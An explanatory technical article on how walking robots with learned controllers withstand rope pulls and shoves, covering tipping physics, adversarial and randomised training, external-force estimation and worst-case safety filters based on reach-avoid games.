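# How walking robots with learned controllers withstand tugging and other external forces, and recover safely

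## What a pull does to a walking robot

A walking robot, which usually has four or two legs, stays upright by adjusting its joints many times a second. If a person tugs at the robot, a leash goes taut or a strap catches on a door handle, the force can upset its balance, and the robot may fall, damage itself or land on somebody. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested a simple case in which a person pulled on a rope tied to a robot dog's torso while the robot walked to a goal.

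Engineers can respond to such a pull in four ways. They can train the walking controller to keep the robot walking despite the pull. They can leave the controller unchanged and add a safety check that overrides it and braces the robot when a fall threatens. They can let the robot give way and step in the direction of the pull. Or they can accept that the robot will sometimes fall, and make those falls harmless. The best choice depends a good deal on how much force a legged robot can take, for how long, and what its controller can do in that time.

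### How a learned controller makes a robot walk

Many legged robots now walk under a learned locomotion controller, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands and that usually gets its skill by trial and error in simulation. (In the rope trials above, a hand-written gait planner did the walking on the researchers' side. What they had trained was the safety controller behind it, a network of the same general kind.)

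*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for three humanoid robots. Fifty times a second, a small network receives the torso's velocity and rotation rate, the direction of gravity relative to the torso, the angle and speed of every joint, its own previous output, and a steering command of three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. It returns a target angle for each joint. None of these inputs measures an outside force, so a pull shows up only through its effects, as the torso drifts or tilts and the joints lag behind their targets. *GS-Playground* (2026) lists similar inputs for the four-legged Unitree Go2 but leaves out the torso's linear velocity, which a pull changes, so the network has to infer it from the other inputs.

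A low-level controller then converts each target angle into motor torque, usually by proportional-derivative (PD) control:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

q is the joint's present angle, q̇ is its speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The rule makes every joint behave like a damped spring whose rest position the network keeps moving. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses k_p = 20 and k_d = 0.5 on a quadruped, so a joint that a rope drags 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) off its target pushes back with 2 newton-metres. This resistance builds up before the network issues a new target. Some designs don't use the spring. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), the network commands torques directly, and the software clips them to what the motors can deliver.

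The network learns to walk through reinforcement learning, which tries out actions, scores the results and shifts the network towards whatever scored well, so nobody has to program the gait step by step. When Zhang and colleagues train their controller to follow steering commands, the score combines a reward for matching the commanded velocity, penalties for jerky or strenuous motion, and a constant bonus for every time step the robot survives. A simulated run ends early if, for instance, the torso drops below half a metre. A robot that falls therefore loses all the reward it could still have earned, which teaches the network to stay upright. Many simulated robots can practise at once. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports running 4,096 in parallel on a single graphics card.

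Simulators get friction, motor response and delays slightly wrong, so a controller that walks well in simulation may fail on hardware. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) describes this "sim-to-real gap" as a common issue for real robots. The 2025 jumping-and-walking work corrected its simulator using measurements of the real motors, started training runs from every reasonable posture, and used domain randomisation, which means training under randomly drawn forces, masses and friction so that the controller copes with variation. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* adds a network, fitted to recordings from the real joints, that predicts the torque the motors actually produce.

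When training a controller for the Unitree G1, the smallest of their three humanoids, Zhang and colleagues randomly vary the static friction of the feet between 0.6 and 1.3, scale the mass of each body part by 0.9 to 1.15, and shift the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 cm. At random moments, up to ten seconds apart, they also change the torso's velocity by up to 0.3 m/s in each horizontal direction (0.5 m/s on the two larger Atlas robots), as if something had bumped into it. They also apply an external force to the G1's torso, but it is at most 5 N along each axis, so the training includes many bumps but little like a person hauling on a rope.

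### Why a tug differs from a shove

A tug is a pulling force on the robot's body, usually through a rope, that lasts from a fraction of a second to many seconds, while a shove is almost instantaneous. Impulse, the force multiplied by the time it acts, determines how much the robot's momentum changes, and a tug and a shove can deliver the same amount. For example, a 50 N pull lasting 0.5 s and a 500 N blow lasting 0.05 s each deliver 25 newton-seconds (N·s). Either would leave an unresisting 15 kg body, roughly a mid-sized robot dog, moving at about 1.7 m/s.

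A robot on its feet can resist, though, and resisting helps more against the long pull than the short blow. During the 500 N blow, the unresisting body would travel about 4 cm and a network running at 50 Hz would issue only two or three commands, so nearly all of the recovery happens afterwards. During the 50 N pull, the body would travel about 42 cm while the network issued 25 commands, each based on new sensor readings. The feet can also push against the ground with 50 N for as long as the pull lasts, in which case the body gains no momentum. They cannot do this against 500 N, because friction under a 15 kg robot is limited to about 150 N even with a friction coefficient of 1. The body would still be moving at more than 1 m/s after the blow.

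A tug's longer duration can also make recovery harder. After a shove, the robot has only its own motion to deal with, but a tug continues while the robot recovers, and the person holding the rope can move from the robot's side to its rear while one of its legs is in the air.

The force also depends on what the robot does. A rope can only pull, so it goes slack when the robot steps towards the puller and tightens when the robot walks on or leans away. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect in their own measurements. One of their controllers moved the robot along with the rope, and in ten attempts they could not pull any harder. If a computer picks the size and direction of a simulated force in advance, that force does not respond to the robot's movements.

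### When a standing robot tips

A robot's support area is the convex hull of its ground contacts, the outline of a rubber band stretched around its feet. A robot standing still on stiff legs, with no outside force on it, stays up without balance control as long as its centre of mass is above that area. *LeggedWalking on Inclined Surfaces* (2023) calls this condition static stability.

A horizontal pull tends to rotate the robot about the edge of the support area nearest the puller. If the rope pulls with force F at height h, its turning moment about that edge is F·h. The robot's weight, mg, acts at a horizontal distance w inside the edge and resists with a moment of mgw. The feet on the far side start to lift when the rope's moment exceeds the weight's, so the limit is

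F = mgw/h

For a robot dog pulled from the side, with round values of m = 15 kg, w = 0.15 m and h = 0.30 m, the limit is 15 × 9.81 × 0.15 / 0.30, or about 74 N. Crouching until the rope attaches at 0.20 m raises the limit to about 110 N. Spreading the feet to a w of 0.20 m at the original height raises it to 98 N. A low stance on four feet therefore helps the robot withstand a stronger pull, and Nguyen and colleagues' safety controller, trained against forces of up to 50 N, uses this posture to protect the robot.

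The formula assumes that the feet grip. A horizontal pull can tip the robot before it slides only if the friction coefficient is at least w/h, which is 0.5 for the standing robot and 0.75 for the crouched one. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.6, the crouched robot would start to slide at about 88 N and never reach its tipping limit. Sliding with all four feet on the ground is not a fall, though it may take the robot somewhere it should not go.

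People are taller than robot dogs, so the rope usually slopes upwards. For a rope that rises at an angle θ from a point on the robot's midline, directly in line with the centre of mass, the same balance of moments gives

F = mgw / (h cos θ + w sin θ)

As the rope gets steeper, the sideways part of the pull shrinks, while the upward part takes weight off the feet. In the standing example, a 30-degree rope lowers the limit from 74 N to 66 N, which is about the lowest it gets, and a 60-degree rope raises it to 79 N. The effect is modest and can raise or lower the limit. On the real robot, too, Nguyen and colleagues found that a steeper rope lowered the force some controllers withstood and raised it for others.

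### Why walking leaves less margin

All of this assumes four planted feet, but a walking robot keeps lifting some of them. In a trot, a common gait for robot dogs, diagonal pairs of legs take turns on the ground, and the support area shrinks to the line between two feet. When the centre of mass is over that line, w in the tipping formula is zero, so the limit is also zero and any pull across the line starts to rotate the body about it. *An Efficient Paradigm for Feasibility Guarantees in Legged Locomotion* (2020) describes the positions where the centre of mass could rest in balance during a trot as a segment along the line between the feet, which an outside force moves off the line. A 50 N pull at a height of 0.30 m on the 15 kg robot shifts the segment by Fh/mg, or about 10 cm, away from the puller.

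In a simulation in *Flying Trot Control Method for Quadruped Robot Based on Trajectory Planning* (2022), a 1.5 kg pendulum struck a trotting quadruped from the side with a momentum of about 2.1 N·s, a twelfth of the 25 N·s above. The trunk rolled by at most 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. It also pitched, although the blow came squarely from the side, because the robot turned about the diagonal between its supporting feet. The same paper notes that disturbances from the side topple quadrupeds more easily than those from the front.

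What keeps a trotting robot up is the next step, provided the foot lands in the right place. In 2006 Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, worked out where that is. A capture point is a point on the ground to which the robot can step in order to come to a complete stop. Their simplest model treats the robot as a point mass that stays at a constant height z above the ground on a massless leg. Such a mass comes to rest exactly over its new foot if the foot lands at a distance

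x = v √(z/g)

ahead of it, where v is its speed. If the capture point already lies within the support area, the robot can stop without stepping, by shifting its pressure on the ground. If the point lies outside, the robot must step. If it lies beyond the leg's reach, the robot needs at least two steps, and may not be able to stop at all.

Pratt and colleagues meant their model for two-legged robots, but it also gives a fair idea of the distances for a robot dog. With z = 0.30 m, the factor √(z/g) is about 0.17 s. If the body is moving sideways at 1.7 m/s, its capture point is 29 cm away, nearly twice the distance to the edge of the standing robot's support, which is 15 cm away. Without taking a step, the robot could absorb a sideways speed of only about 0.86 m/s, which corresponds to an impulse of about 13 N·s.

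The formula also applies only once the push has ended. If a 50 N pull continues, the foot has to land a further Fz/mg, again about 10 cm, towards the puller so that the robot can lean back against the rope. If the person then lets go, the robot is left leaning 10 cm away from the puller and has to recover from the release as well.

### Robots on two legs

Humanoids tip more easily for their weight than robot dogs do. A 90 kg humanoid (again a round number) whose toes reach 0.10 m in front of its centre of mass has a tipping limit of about 88 N when pulled forward at chest height, 1.0 m above the ground. That is hardly more than the limit for the robot dog, which has a sixth of the weight. The limit is even lower during a step, when the robot stands on one foot, particularly if the pull is sideways. With the centre of mass at 0.9 m, √(z/g) is 0.30 s, compared with 0.17 s for the dog, so the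 humanoid falls more slowly. But it needs a longer step to stop the fall, about 50 cm if it is moving at 1.7 m/s.

Flat feet give a humanoid some options that a robot with point feet lacks. In *Grounding the Three-Dimensional Divergent Component of Motion*, Schuller, Mesesan and colleagues (2026) describe four strategies for recovering from a push, taken from studies of people. The ankle strategy shifts the pressure within the foot. The hip strategy swings the upper body to generate angular momentum. The height-variation strategy accelerates the body upwards, which presses the feet harder against the ground and increases their grip. The fourth strategy is to step. Each strategy is limited by the feet's contact with the ground, because a foot tilts when the pressure reaches its edge, slides when the horizontal force exceeds friction, and twists when friction cannot resist the turning moment.

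A robot cannot keep swinging its torso or rising indefinitely, so Schuller and colleagues treat the hip and height-variation strategies as limited in time. These strategies can absorb a shove but work poorly against a sustained pull. Stepping can continue as long as there is floor to step on. A humanoid that is already walking only needs to move its next foothold, while one that is standing has to begin a step. Schuller and colleagues' controller starts a step when the ankle strategy is close to its limit. People seem to step sooner, since the human studies they cite found that stepping begins early in a recovery and is not necessarily a last resort.

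Simulated push tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much stepping and whole-body motion can help. Their controller kept the Atlas R1 humanoid up under pushes of as much as 1,400 N along the main directions, each lasting 0.2 s. The strongest push delivered an impulse of 280 N·s, enough to accelerate an unresisting 90 kg body from rest to 3.1 m/s. When walking forward, the robot withstood harder pushes from the front or back than from the side, but its wider stance when sidestepping reversed this pattern. These limits apply only to brief pushes. A robot of that weight could not stand its ground against a steady 1,400 N, since even with a friction coefficient of 1 its feet can push back with no more than about 880 N.

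## The case for training the controller itself to withstand pulls

The most direct way to handle a pull is to train the walking controller to keep the robot walking through it. The network that moves the legs already picks new joint targets fifty times a second. If its training has included enough pulls, the robot can begin to lean or sidestep almost as soon as its torso starts to tilt, while still heading towards its goal. This approach doesn't need a second program to predict falls and take over, so it avoids false alarms that stop the robot and handovers that come too late. It also takes little computing time. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.1 ms per decision on the G1's onboard processor, out of the 20 ms between decisions. The network learns from falls in simulation, where they damage nothing.

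Much then depends on which forces the network practises against.

### Random pushes and growing forces

The simplest method is to push the simulated robot at random moments during training. This can prepare it for much stronger pushes than it trained on, as it did for the Atlas R1 with the *HuMBLE* controller. A second controller, trained with the same randomisation but without human motion data, was about as robust, so the robustness does not seem to come from imitating people.

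The robot's tolerance varies with the direction of the push, though. When walking forward, it withstands pushes from the front and back better than others, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its legs swinging along the line of travel and landing far apart in that direction. A single figure for the push a robot can take therefore means little without the direction and the gait. The figure also depends on what counts as a fall, here a torso that tilts more than 30 degrees or sinks below 40% of its standing height. This criterion ignores where the robot ends up, so a long stagger counts as a success if the robot stays upright.

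Many developers train the network with a curriculum, starting with weak forces and raising them as it improves. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, used one with disturbances in six directions. They started from a hand-designed controller that could already make a four-legged robot trot, and trained a network to adjust its footholds, gait timing and other settings. Average survival over a grid of simulated disturbances was 77.29%, compared with 50.35% for a model-based comparison controller. Of the adjustments they tested, foothold placement contributed most, as the capture-point model suggests.

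Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, applied a curriculum to the hands of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. One network controls the lower body and another the arms. Both train together, so the legs learn to cope with whatever reaches them through the arms. The forces stay within what the arm motors can bear. A force on the hand loads each arm joint with a torque equal to the force times its lever arm about that joint, on top of the torque that holds up the arm itself. Along each axis i, the largest admissible force is the one at which the first joint j reaches its limit:

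F_i,max = min_j (τ_limit,j − τ_gravity,j) / |J_ji|

J_ji is the lever arm. If a wrist motor can deliver 5 N·m, uses 1 N·m to counter gravity, and has a lever arm of 0.1 m, the remaining 4 N·m can withstand a force of up to 40 N. The simulator samples forces within these limits and multiplies them by a factor that rises during training. While the robot walks, the horizontal part of the force points against its direction of travel, like the pull of a taut leash.

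Ignoring the motors' limits raised the arms' tracking error under large simulated forces by 69% and the error in walking velocity by 38%. On hardware, the robots pulled carts with forces of up to 100 N, reported as 30% of body weight. Pulling a cart is closer to being tugged than a 0.2-second push is, but a cart resists only while the robot drags it. A person on a rope can also pull a robot that is standing still, and can change the direction of the pull.

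### Learned opponents

A 50 N pull may be harmless while all four feet are down but dangerous in the middle of a step, and drawing forces at random doesn't account for this. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024), Long, Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the random draw with an adversary, a second network that chooses the force according to the robot's state. They wanted pushes that bring the robot to the "most unstable but recoverable state", since there is little to learn from a force that no controller could survive. To keep the joint training stable, they limited the ratio of disruption to force, so that only a large push may cause a large disruption. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances. They tested the controller in simulation and on hardware, including a task in which a four-legged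 robot walks on its hind legs alone. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), learned pushes toppled an already trained controller, which was then trained further against them.

An adversary that attacks all the time causes a problem of its own. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep on Going*, found that constant attacks made humanoid controllers over-cautious. When nothing disturbed them, these controllers lost more performance than ones trained with random variation. The authors' remedy, SA2RT, charges the adversary for every attack:

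adversary's score = Σ_t (damage_t − λ b_t)

b_t is 1 if the adversary attacks at time step t and 0 if it does not, and λ is the price of an attack. The adversary learns to save its attacks for vulnerable moments. In one simulated run it made a few attacks as the robot stepped from flat ground onto stairs, and the robot fell. Training alternates between the two networks, each improving while the other stays fixed. The price needs tuning: performance improved as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then declined as attacks became too rare to teach much.

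These attacks corrupt sensor readings and joint commands instead of applying forces. They are somewhat like a tug, because a pull also reaches the network as unexpected readings from the torso and joints. Unlike a false reading, though, a pull also drags the robot along.

In simulation, controllers trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the learned attacks. SA2RT controllers succeeded in 97.4% and 95.7%, respectively. They had trained against this kind of attack, so the 95.7% is weak evidence of how they would handle a person pulling on a rope. The trials on a real G1 are stronger evidence because the adversary was absent and the difficulty came from the terrain. In those trials, success rose from 47% to 84% on stairs and from 54% to 90% on slopes, with 50 trials per terrain, but none of them involved a pull.

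### Estimating the pull

The controllers described so far have to infer a pull from its effects, which can be ambiguous, so they would have less to infer if they were given the force. A robot drifting sideways should step and straighten up if a bump caused the drift, but lean against the pull if a rope is causing it. The distance it has to shift its balance is the force times the height of the pull, divided by the robot's weight (Fh/mg). For a 35 kg humanoid pulled at a height of 0.8 m, that is 9 cm at 40 N and 14 cm at 60 N.

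Humanoids rarely carry sensors that could measure outside forces on the whole body. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, released in June, calculate the force from the robot's own mechanics instead and give the result to the walking network. They start from the equation of motion:

M v̇ + C v + g = τ_m + τ_e

M is the robot's inertia in its current posture, v contains the speeds of the torso and joints, C v covers effects of motion such as centrifugal force, g is gravity, and τ_m is the effort of the motors. τ_e includes everything else that acts on the robot, such as a rope, as well as errors in the model, such as unmodelled joint friction.

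Solving directly for τ_e requires the acceleration v̇, which would have to be calculated from differences between successive speed readings, and this magnifies noise. In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried an acceleration-based estimate on a four-legged robot, and the robot soon lost its balance and fell.

*ADAPT* avoids acceleration by following the robot's momentum, p = M v, which changes at the rate

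ṗ = τ_m + τ_e + β

where β = Cᵀv − g collects the known effects of motion and gravity. If the momentum changes differently from what the motors and β account for, something outside must be responsible. The estimate τ̂ moves towards the true value at a speed that depends on a gain K:

dτ̂/dt = K (τ_e − τ̂)

τ_e is unknown, but the substitution z = τ̂ − K p removes it:

dz/dt = −K (β + τ_m + τ̂), with τ̂ = z + K p

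Everything on the right now comes from the sensors, the motor commands or the model. The result has 35 components: three forces and three turning moments on the robot's base, and one torque for each of the G1's 29 joints. The software smooths them, then divides the forces by the robot's weight and each joint torque by its motor's limit. A 60 N pull on a 35 kg robot appears as about 0.17.

On the real robot, K is 3 per second, so when a steady pull begins, the raw estimate reaches 63% of the true force after a third of a second and 95% after one second. A 0.2-second shove ends when the raw estimate is only at 45%, and smoothing adds further delay. The method therefore suits tugs better than shoves, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the delay with impulsive pushes. The estimate also lags when the person lets go of the rope, so the network briefly receives an estimate of a force that is no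 longer there. A larger K would shorten these delays but amplify sensor noise.

The calculation also needs the torso's velocity, which *ADAPT* gets from a laser scanner. With K = 3, a sudden error of 0.1 m/s in that reading would produce a false force of about 10 N on a 35 kg robot before smoothing. Zhang, Kang and colleagues report that velocity estimates on the G1 can become noisy and drift outdoors. They trained a version of the *HuMBLE* controller that does not use these estimates, but it is less accurate.

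### The pulling tests

Lyu and colleagues trained their controller in two stages. It first learned to walk undisturbed, with the force estimate already among its inputs, and then practised against increasing forces on the torso and hands. In the simulated torso-pulling test, the robot had to walk straight ahead at 0.5, 0.8 or 1.1 m/s for ten seconds while a constant horizontal force pulled its torso forwards or backwards. The force went up to 60 N, 50% above the training maximum of 40 N. Another test, at 1.1 m/s, applied 40 N and 60 N in eight directions. They ran each condition with ten random seeds and compared the controller with one that had the same design and training but no force estimate.

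With the estimate, the robot kept closer to its commanded speed and drifted less to the side and in heading, particularly under stronger pulls. The advantage held at 60 N and across directions. A 60 N pull lasting ten seconds delivers an impulse of 600 N·s, more than twice that of the hardest push on the Atlas R1, although the force is far smaller. Because the pull lasts so long, this is one of the more relevant tests for a leash or rope. However, it measured how accurately the robot walked and did not determine the force at which it falls. The simulated force was also constant, so it did not slacken when the robot gave way or tighten when it resisted.

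An operator applied forces to the torso and shoulder of a real G1 while it stood still. The robot resisted more strongly with the estimate than without it and adjusted its whole posture against the force. The evidence is photographs without force measurements, so the trial supports the simulation results but doesn't establish how many newtons the robot can withstand. Tests with weights in one hand were more systematic, with loads of up to 4 kg and three trials per condition. The robot leaned away from the weight and walked a straighter line than with the comparison controller, under which the load pulled the robot over to one side.

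Han and colleagues feed the estimate to the network and also subtract it from the torque command at each joint, so part of the correction does not depend on what the network has learned. In simulation, they pushed a walking four-legged robot sideways with 80 N for 0.48 s. The robot has a mass of 11.6 kg, so the push would have accelerated it to 3.3 m/s sideways if nothing had resisted. It was back on its commanded course 72 ms after the force ended. Recovery took 144 ms with the torque correction alone, and 204 and 300 ms under two controllers without such an estimate.

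The speed of the estimate cannot explain this result, because at the gain Han and colleagues used, 1 per second, the estimate would have reached only about 38% of a constant force by the end of the push. They credit the trained controller and the compensation working together. The test covers one push in one direction, but on hardware the same controller also kept the robot walking with 11.5 kg on its back, after training with at most 3 kg. The comparison controller failed at 8 kg.

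### Learning the estimate instead

In *ReACT*, released in November, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to estimate the force and turning moment on the G1's torso from the robot's last 15 sensor readings, which cover about 0.3 s of motion. The simulator provides the true values, so the network can learn from labelled examples. With 2 to 4 kg in one simulated hand, the network's typical error in the sideways force was between 0.17 and 0.41 N.

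*ADAPT*'s calculation is based on mechanics, so in principle it holds for forces that never came up in training. A learned estimate may not hold for such forces, and *ReACT* was tested with loads of up to 4 kg, within its training range of up to 6 kg. But *ReACT*'s controller does not need the torso's linear velocity. Nobody has yet compared the two directly, because *ADAPT*'s code was not public when Wang and colleagues ran their experiments.

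Their results suggest that an estimate is only part of the solution. In training, they run matched copies of the robot with no load, a load in the left hand and a load in the right, give all three the same commands, and lower the score when their movements diverge. The estimate also adjusts the signals inside the walking network so that mirror-image loads produce mirror-image responses. When they supplied the same estimate as an ordinary input instead, the average error in forward speed on straight walks rose from 0.06 to 0.23 m/s.

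On a real G1 with 1.5 kg in one hand, *ReACT* reached the goal without a collision in all 40 navigation runs, while the released *FALCON* controller collided in all 40. This difference concerns steering. In simulation *FALCON* turned off course even without a load, and both controllers completed the illustrated test walks without falling. A weight in the hand also pulls more steadily than a person on a rope.

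### The price in accuracy

A common objection is that broad training makes a robot robust but less precise. A network trained to handle every payload, floor and push, but unable to identify which one is present, may learn a compromise that suits none of them well. Han and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both raise this objection to domain randomisation. In an experiment consistent with it, *ReACT* varied the hand loads independently and dropped the comparison between matched runs. The average error in forward speed was then 0.34 m/s at commanded speeds of 0.8 and 1.0 m/s.

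Force estimation can reduce the loss of accuracy by giving the network information about its situation. Across eleven simulated changes in payload, balance and motor strength, *PACE* cut the velocity error by 57% relative to a baseline without the estimate. With an 11 kg payload, the error fell from 0.48 to 0.19 m/s. *SA2RT* instead chooses the training disturbances more carefully. On undisturbed simulated terrain, its velocity error was 0.19 m/s, against 0.25 m/s for a controller trained with random variation. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from how the training is done, and better methods can recover much of it.

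Zhou, Zhang and colleagues add in *HAC-LOCO* that controllers built mainly for robustness often make robots move stiffly and waste energy. *ADAPT* partly addresses this with an optional penalty on sharp loads in the leg joints. The penalty made the real G1 put its feet down more softly, but softer steps do not make the robot yield to a person.

### No warning before the limit

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a walking network's joint targets don't show the operator how much more force the robot can take. The network returns them whether the robot is stable or about to topple. *FALCON* keeps its training forces within the arm motors' limits, but it gives no warning when a real force exceeds them.

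An explicit estimate at least gives the operator a number to monitor. Han and colleagues point out that their estimate is in physical units, unlike the abstract internal signals of most adaptive controllers, and *ADAPT* expresses joint loads as a share of what each motor can deliver. An operator could set an alarm on either estimate, but neither paper does so or says where the threshold should be.

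A single threshold would be hard to justify in any case, because the force that topples a robot changes as its feet lift and land, while *ADAPT*'s estimate of a steady pull stays much the same. To tell how close the robot is to falling, the software would have to predict where the robot's current motion leads if the pull continues or gets worse.

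## A safety filter trained against a worst-case opponent

To predict whether a pull will topple the robot, the software must assume how much worse the pull could get. Jaime Fernández Fisac's research group at Princeton University sets a limit on the force and requires the robot to stay up under any pull within that limit, whatever its direction and timing. A safety filter enforces this requirement while the robot works. It lets the task policy, the controller that does the robot's job, act unless that would endanger the robot, and otherwise gives control to a fallback policy trained only for safety.

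The rope trials in *Gameplay Filters* tested a safety filter that Nguyen and colleagues built in 2024, with a fallback policy trained against a learned adversary. They describe it as the first filter on a legged robot to use a complete model of the robot's motion. Earlier filters relied on simplified models that are accurate only near a normal gait, so they could become useless once a pull had knocked the robot out of that gait.

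### A rated load for robots

Nguyen and colleagues compare their requirement to the rated load of an elevator and argue that robots that could hurt people should meet the same standard. Engineers certify an elevator for all loads up to 300 kg, not for 95% of them, and any failure within the rating breaks a promise to the public. Similarly, a robot rated for 50 N would have to withstand every pull up to 50 N, including one that comes at the worst moment of its stride.

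The alternative is to require the robot to withstand, say, 99% of pulls. If people tug at such a robot a hundred times a day, it falls about once a day. The designer must also know how often each kind of pull occurs, which is difficult for a robot that works among strangers. These frequencies can also change, because a child who discovers that a jerk at a certain moment topples the robot may well try it again. A worst-case requirement avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common any pull is.

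Nguyen and colleagues argue that "worst case" means the worst within a stated set of conditions, so a robot's caution depends on what the set includes. They are replying to critics who say that worst-case design makes robots too cautious to be useful. A robot that must survive every pull up to 50 N may be less cautious than one that must survive 95% of pulls from a range reaching 200 N. If the robot keeps bracing against events that nobody cares about, the designer should remove them from the set. Their filter helps by recording the simulated fall that prompted each override, so the designer can judge whether the robot should have avoided it.

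This is a good answer to how large the limit should be, but limiting only the size of the force still allows it to change unrealistically fast. Nguyen and colleagues bound the force separately at each simulation step, which lasts a hundredth of a second. A permitted force could therefore switch from 50 N to the left to 50 N to the right in one step, which nobody holding a rope can do. Lowering the limit would exclude realistic pulls along with impossible ones. To exclude only the impossible ones, the designer would also have to limit how quickly the force can change.

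The elevator comparison also has a weakness, because an overloaded elevator can sound an alarm and stay where it is, whereas a robot cannot stop a person from pulling with 150 N. A rating therefore protects the robot only if it exceeds the forces people apply. In the group's rope trials, some pulls were more than four times the 50 N limit.

### Stating the requirement exactly

The mathematics starts with the robot's dynamics, the rule that gives its next state:

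x′ = f(x, u, d)

x is the robot's present state and x′ its state one time step later. For Nguyen and colleagues' robot dogs, x has 36 numbers. Half of them give the position and orientation of the torso and the angles of the twelve joints, and the other half give the speeds at which these change. u is the controller's action, a change in the target angle of each joint. d is the disturbance, with three numbers for the force and three for the point where it acts. f doesn't have to be a formula that anyone can write down. Here it is an ordinary physics simulator, PyBullet, which takes x, u and d and returns x′.

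The operational design domain is the set of conditions within which the robot must stay safe. Here it consists of flat ground, the simulator's model of the robot, a force of up to 50 N in any direction anywhere on the torso, and the states in which an operator may switch the robot on. The force partly stands in for simulator errors, such as slightly wrong masses or motor responses, whose effects resemble those of an unexpected push.

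The adversary can apply its force only within a box 20 cm long, 20 cm wide and 5 cm high, which is a smaller area than "anywhere on the torso" suggests. It can therefore twist the robot about its vertical axis with at most about 7 N·m of torque. A 50 N sideways pull on a rope tied 20 cm in front of the box's centre would produce 10 N·m, so the robot never trained against such a pull even though it is within the rated force. A rating for real use would have to specify where the rope may attach as well as how hard people may pull.

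The failure set, F, contains the states the robot must never enter, here those in which a part other than a foot touches the ground. The safety requirement is that the robot stays out of F from every permitted starting state and under every sequence of permitted disturbances. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) gives the same requirement and warns that a single controller must work against all disturbances. A different controller for each disturbance would not be enough, because nobody knows in advance which disturbance will occur.

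From some states, no controller can keep the robot out of F indefinitely. For example, a robot already toppling sideways at speed will hit the ground whatever its legs do. The remaining states make up the maximal safe set. An ideal filter would allow every action that is certain to keep the robot inside this set and override all others, so it would never permit an avoidable fall or interrupt the robot needlessly. The difficulty is determining which states belong to the set.

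### The reach–avoid game

Checking that a robot stays up forever would take an endless simulation. Nguyen and colleagues instead check, in finite time, whether the robot can reach a target set, T, without first entering F. T contains states from which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For a robot dog, these are low, nearly motionless stances on four feet.

Two margins measure how the robot is doing. The failure margin g is negative in the failure set:

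g = min{lowest torso corner − 0.10 m, lowest knee − 0.05 m}

The "corners" are those of a box fitted tightly around the torso. If the lowest corner is 20 cm above the ground and the lowest knee is 9 cm above it, then g is 0.04, the smaller of 0.10 and 0.04. The thresholds make g negative slightly before a corner or knee touches the ground.

The target margin ℓ is the smallest of several differences between a threshold and a measurement, and it is zero or positive in the target set T. For the robot to be in T, its torso must turn at no more than 10 degrees per second about any axis and move at no more than 0.2 m/s in any direction. The torso's highest corner must be no more than 40 cm above the ground, and all four feet must be within 5 cm of the ground. Because ℓ combines distances and speeds, its sign matters more than its size.

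By the tipping formula, the crouched 15 kg robot in the earlier example tips at about 110 N. That is more than twice the permitted force, so a robot can plausibly stay in T. But Nguyen and colleagues chose T by experiment and do not prove that their simple stance controller can hold the robot there under every permitted force.

The game pits the controller against the adversary for a fixed number of steps, up to a final step H. Its outcome from step k is

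J_k = max over τ from k to H of min{ℓ(x_τ), min over s from k to τ of g(x_s)}

τ is the step at which the robot's arrival counts, and s runs through all the steps up to then. For each possible τ, the formula takes the smaller of two numbers, the target margin at τ and the lowest failure margin so far. The outcome is the best result over all τ. It is zero or positive if the robot reaches the target without failing first, and negative otherwise.

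Suppose a person tugs a robot sideways and it slows from 0.7 to 0.3 and then to 0.18 m/s as it crouches. If speed determines whether it is in the target set, ℓ is −0.5, −0.1 and 0.02 at the three steps. Let g be 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06 at the same steps.

| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure margin g | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Lowest g so far | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Target margin ℓ | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
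| Smaller of ℓ and lowest g so far | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

The largest number in the bottom row is 0.02, so the robot wins. If g drops to −0.01 at the second step because a knee sinks too low, the bottom row becomes −0.5, −0.1 and −0.01. The outcome is then −0.01, and the robot loses even though it ends up in the target stance, because getting up after a fall does not cancel the loss.

The robot must reach a target, not just avoid a fall for the next few steps, because a simulation that ends while the robot is still upright may end just before it falls. Fallback policies that Nguyen and colleagues trained only to avoid failure also did badly on the real robot, where they overreacted and flipped it over before anyone had pulled on it.

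### Solving the game backwards

The value V_k(x) is the outcome from state x at step k if both sides play as well as possible. It can be worked out from the last step backwards. At step H no time is left, so the robot wins only if it is in the target set and outside the failure set:

V_H(x) = min{g(x), ℓ(x)}

At any earlier step, the robot can count its arrival now, which gives ℓ(x), or carry on, which gives the value of the next state. It takes the better of the two, but the result cannot exceed its present failure margin. This gives the Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who studied games of pursuit in the 1950s:

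V_k(x) = max_u min_d min{g(x), max{ℓ(x), V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d))}}

In the example, with the moves already fixed, the third step's value is min{0.06, 0.02} = 0.02. The second step's value is min{0.04, max{−0.1, 0.02}} = 0.02, and the first step's is min{0.10, max{−0.5, 0.02}} = 0.02, the same outcome as before. With the dip, the second step's value becomes −0.01, which makes the first step's value −0.01 too.

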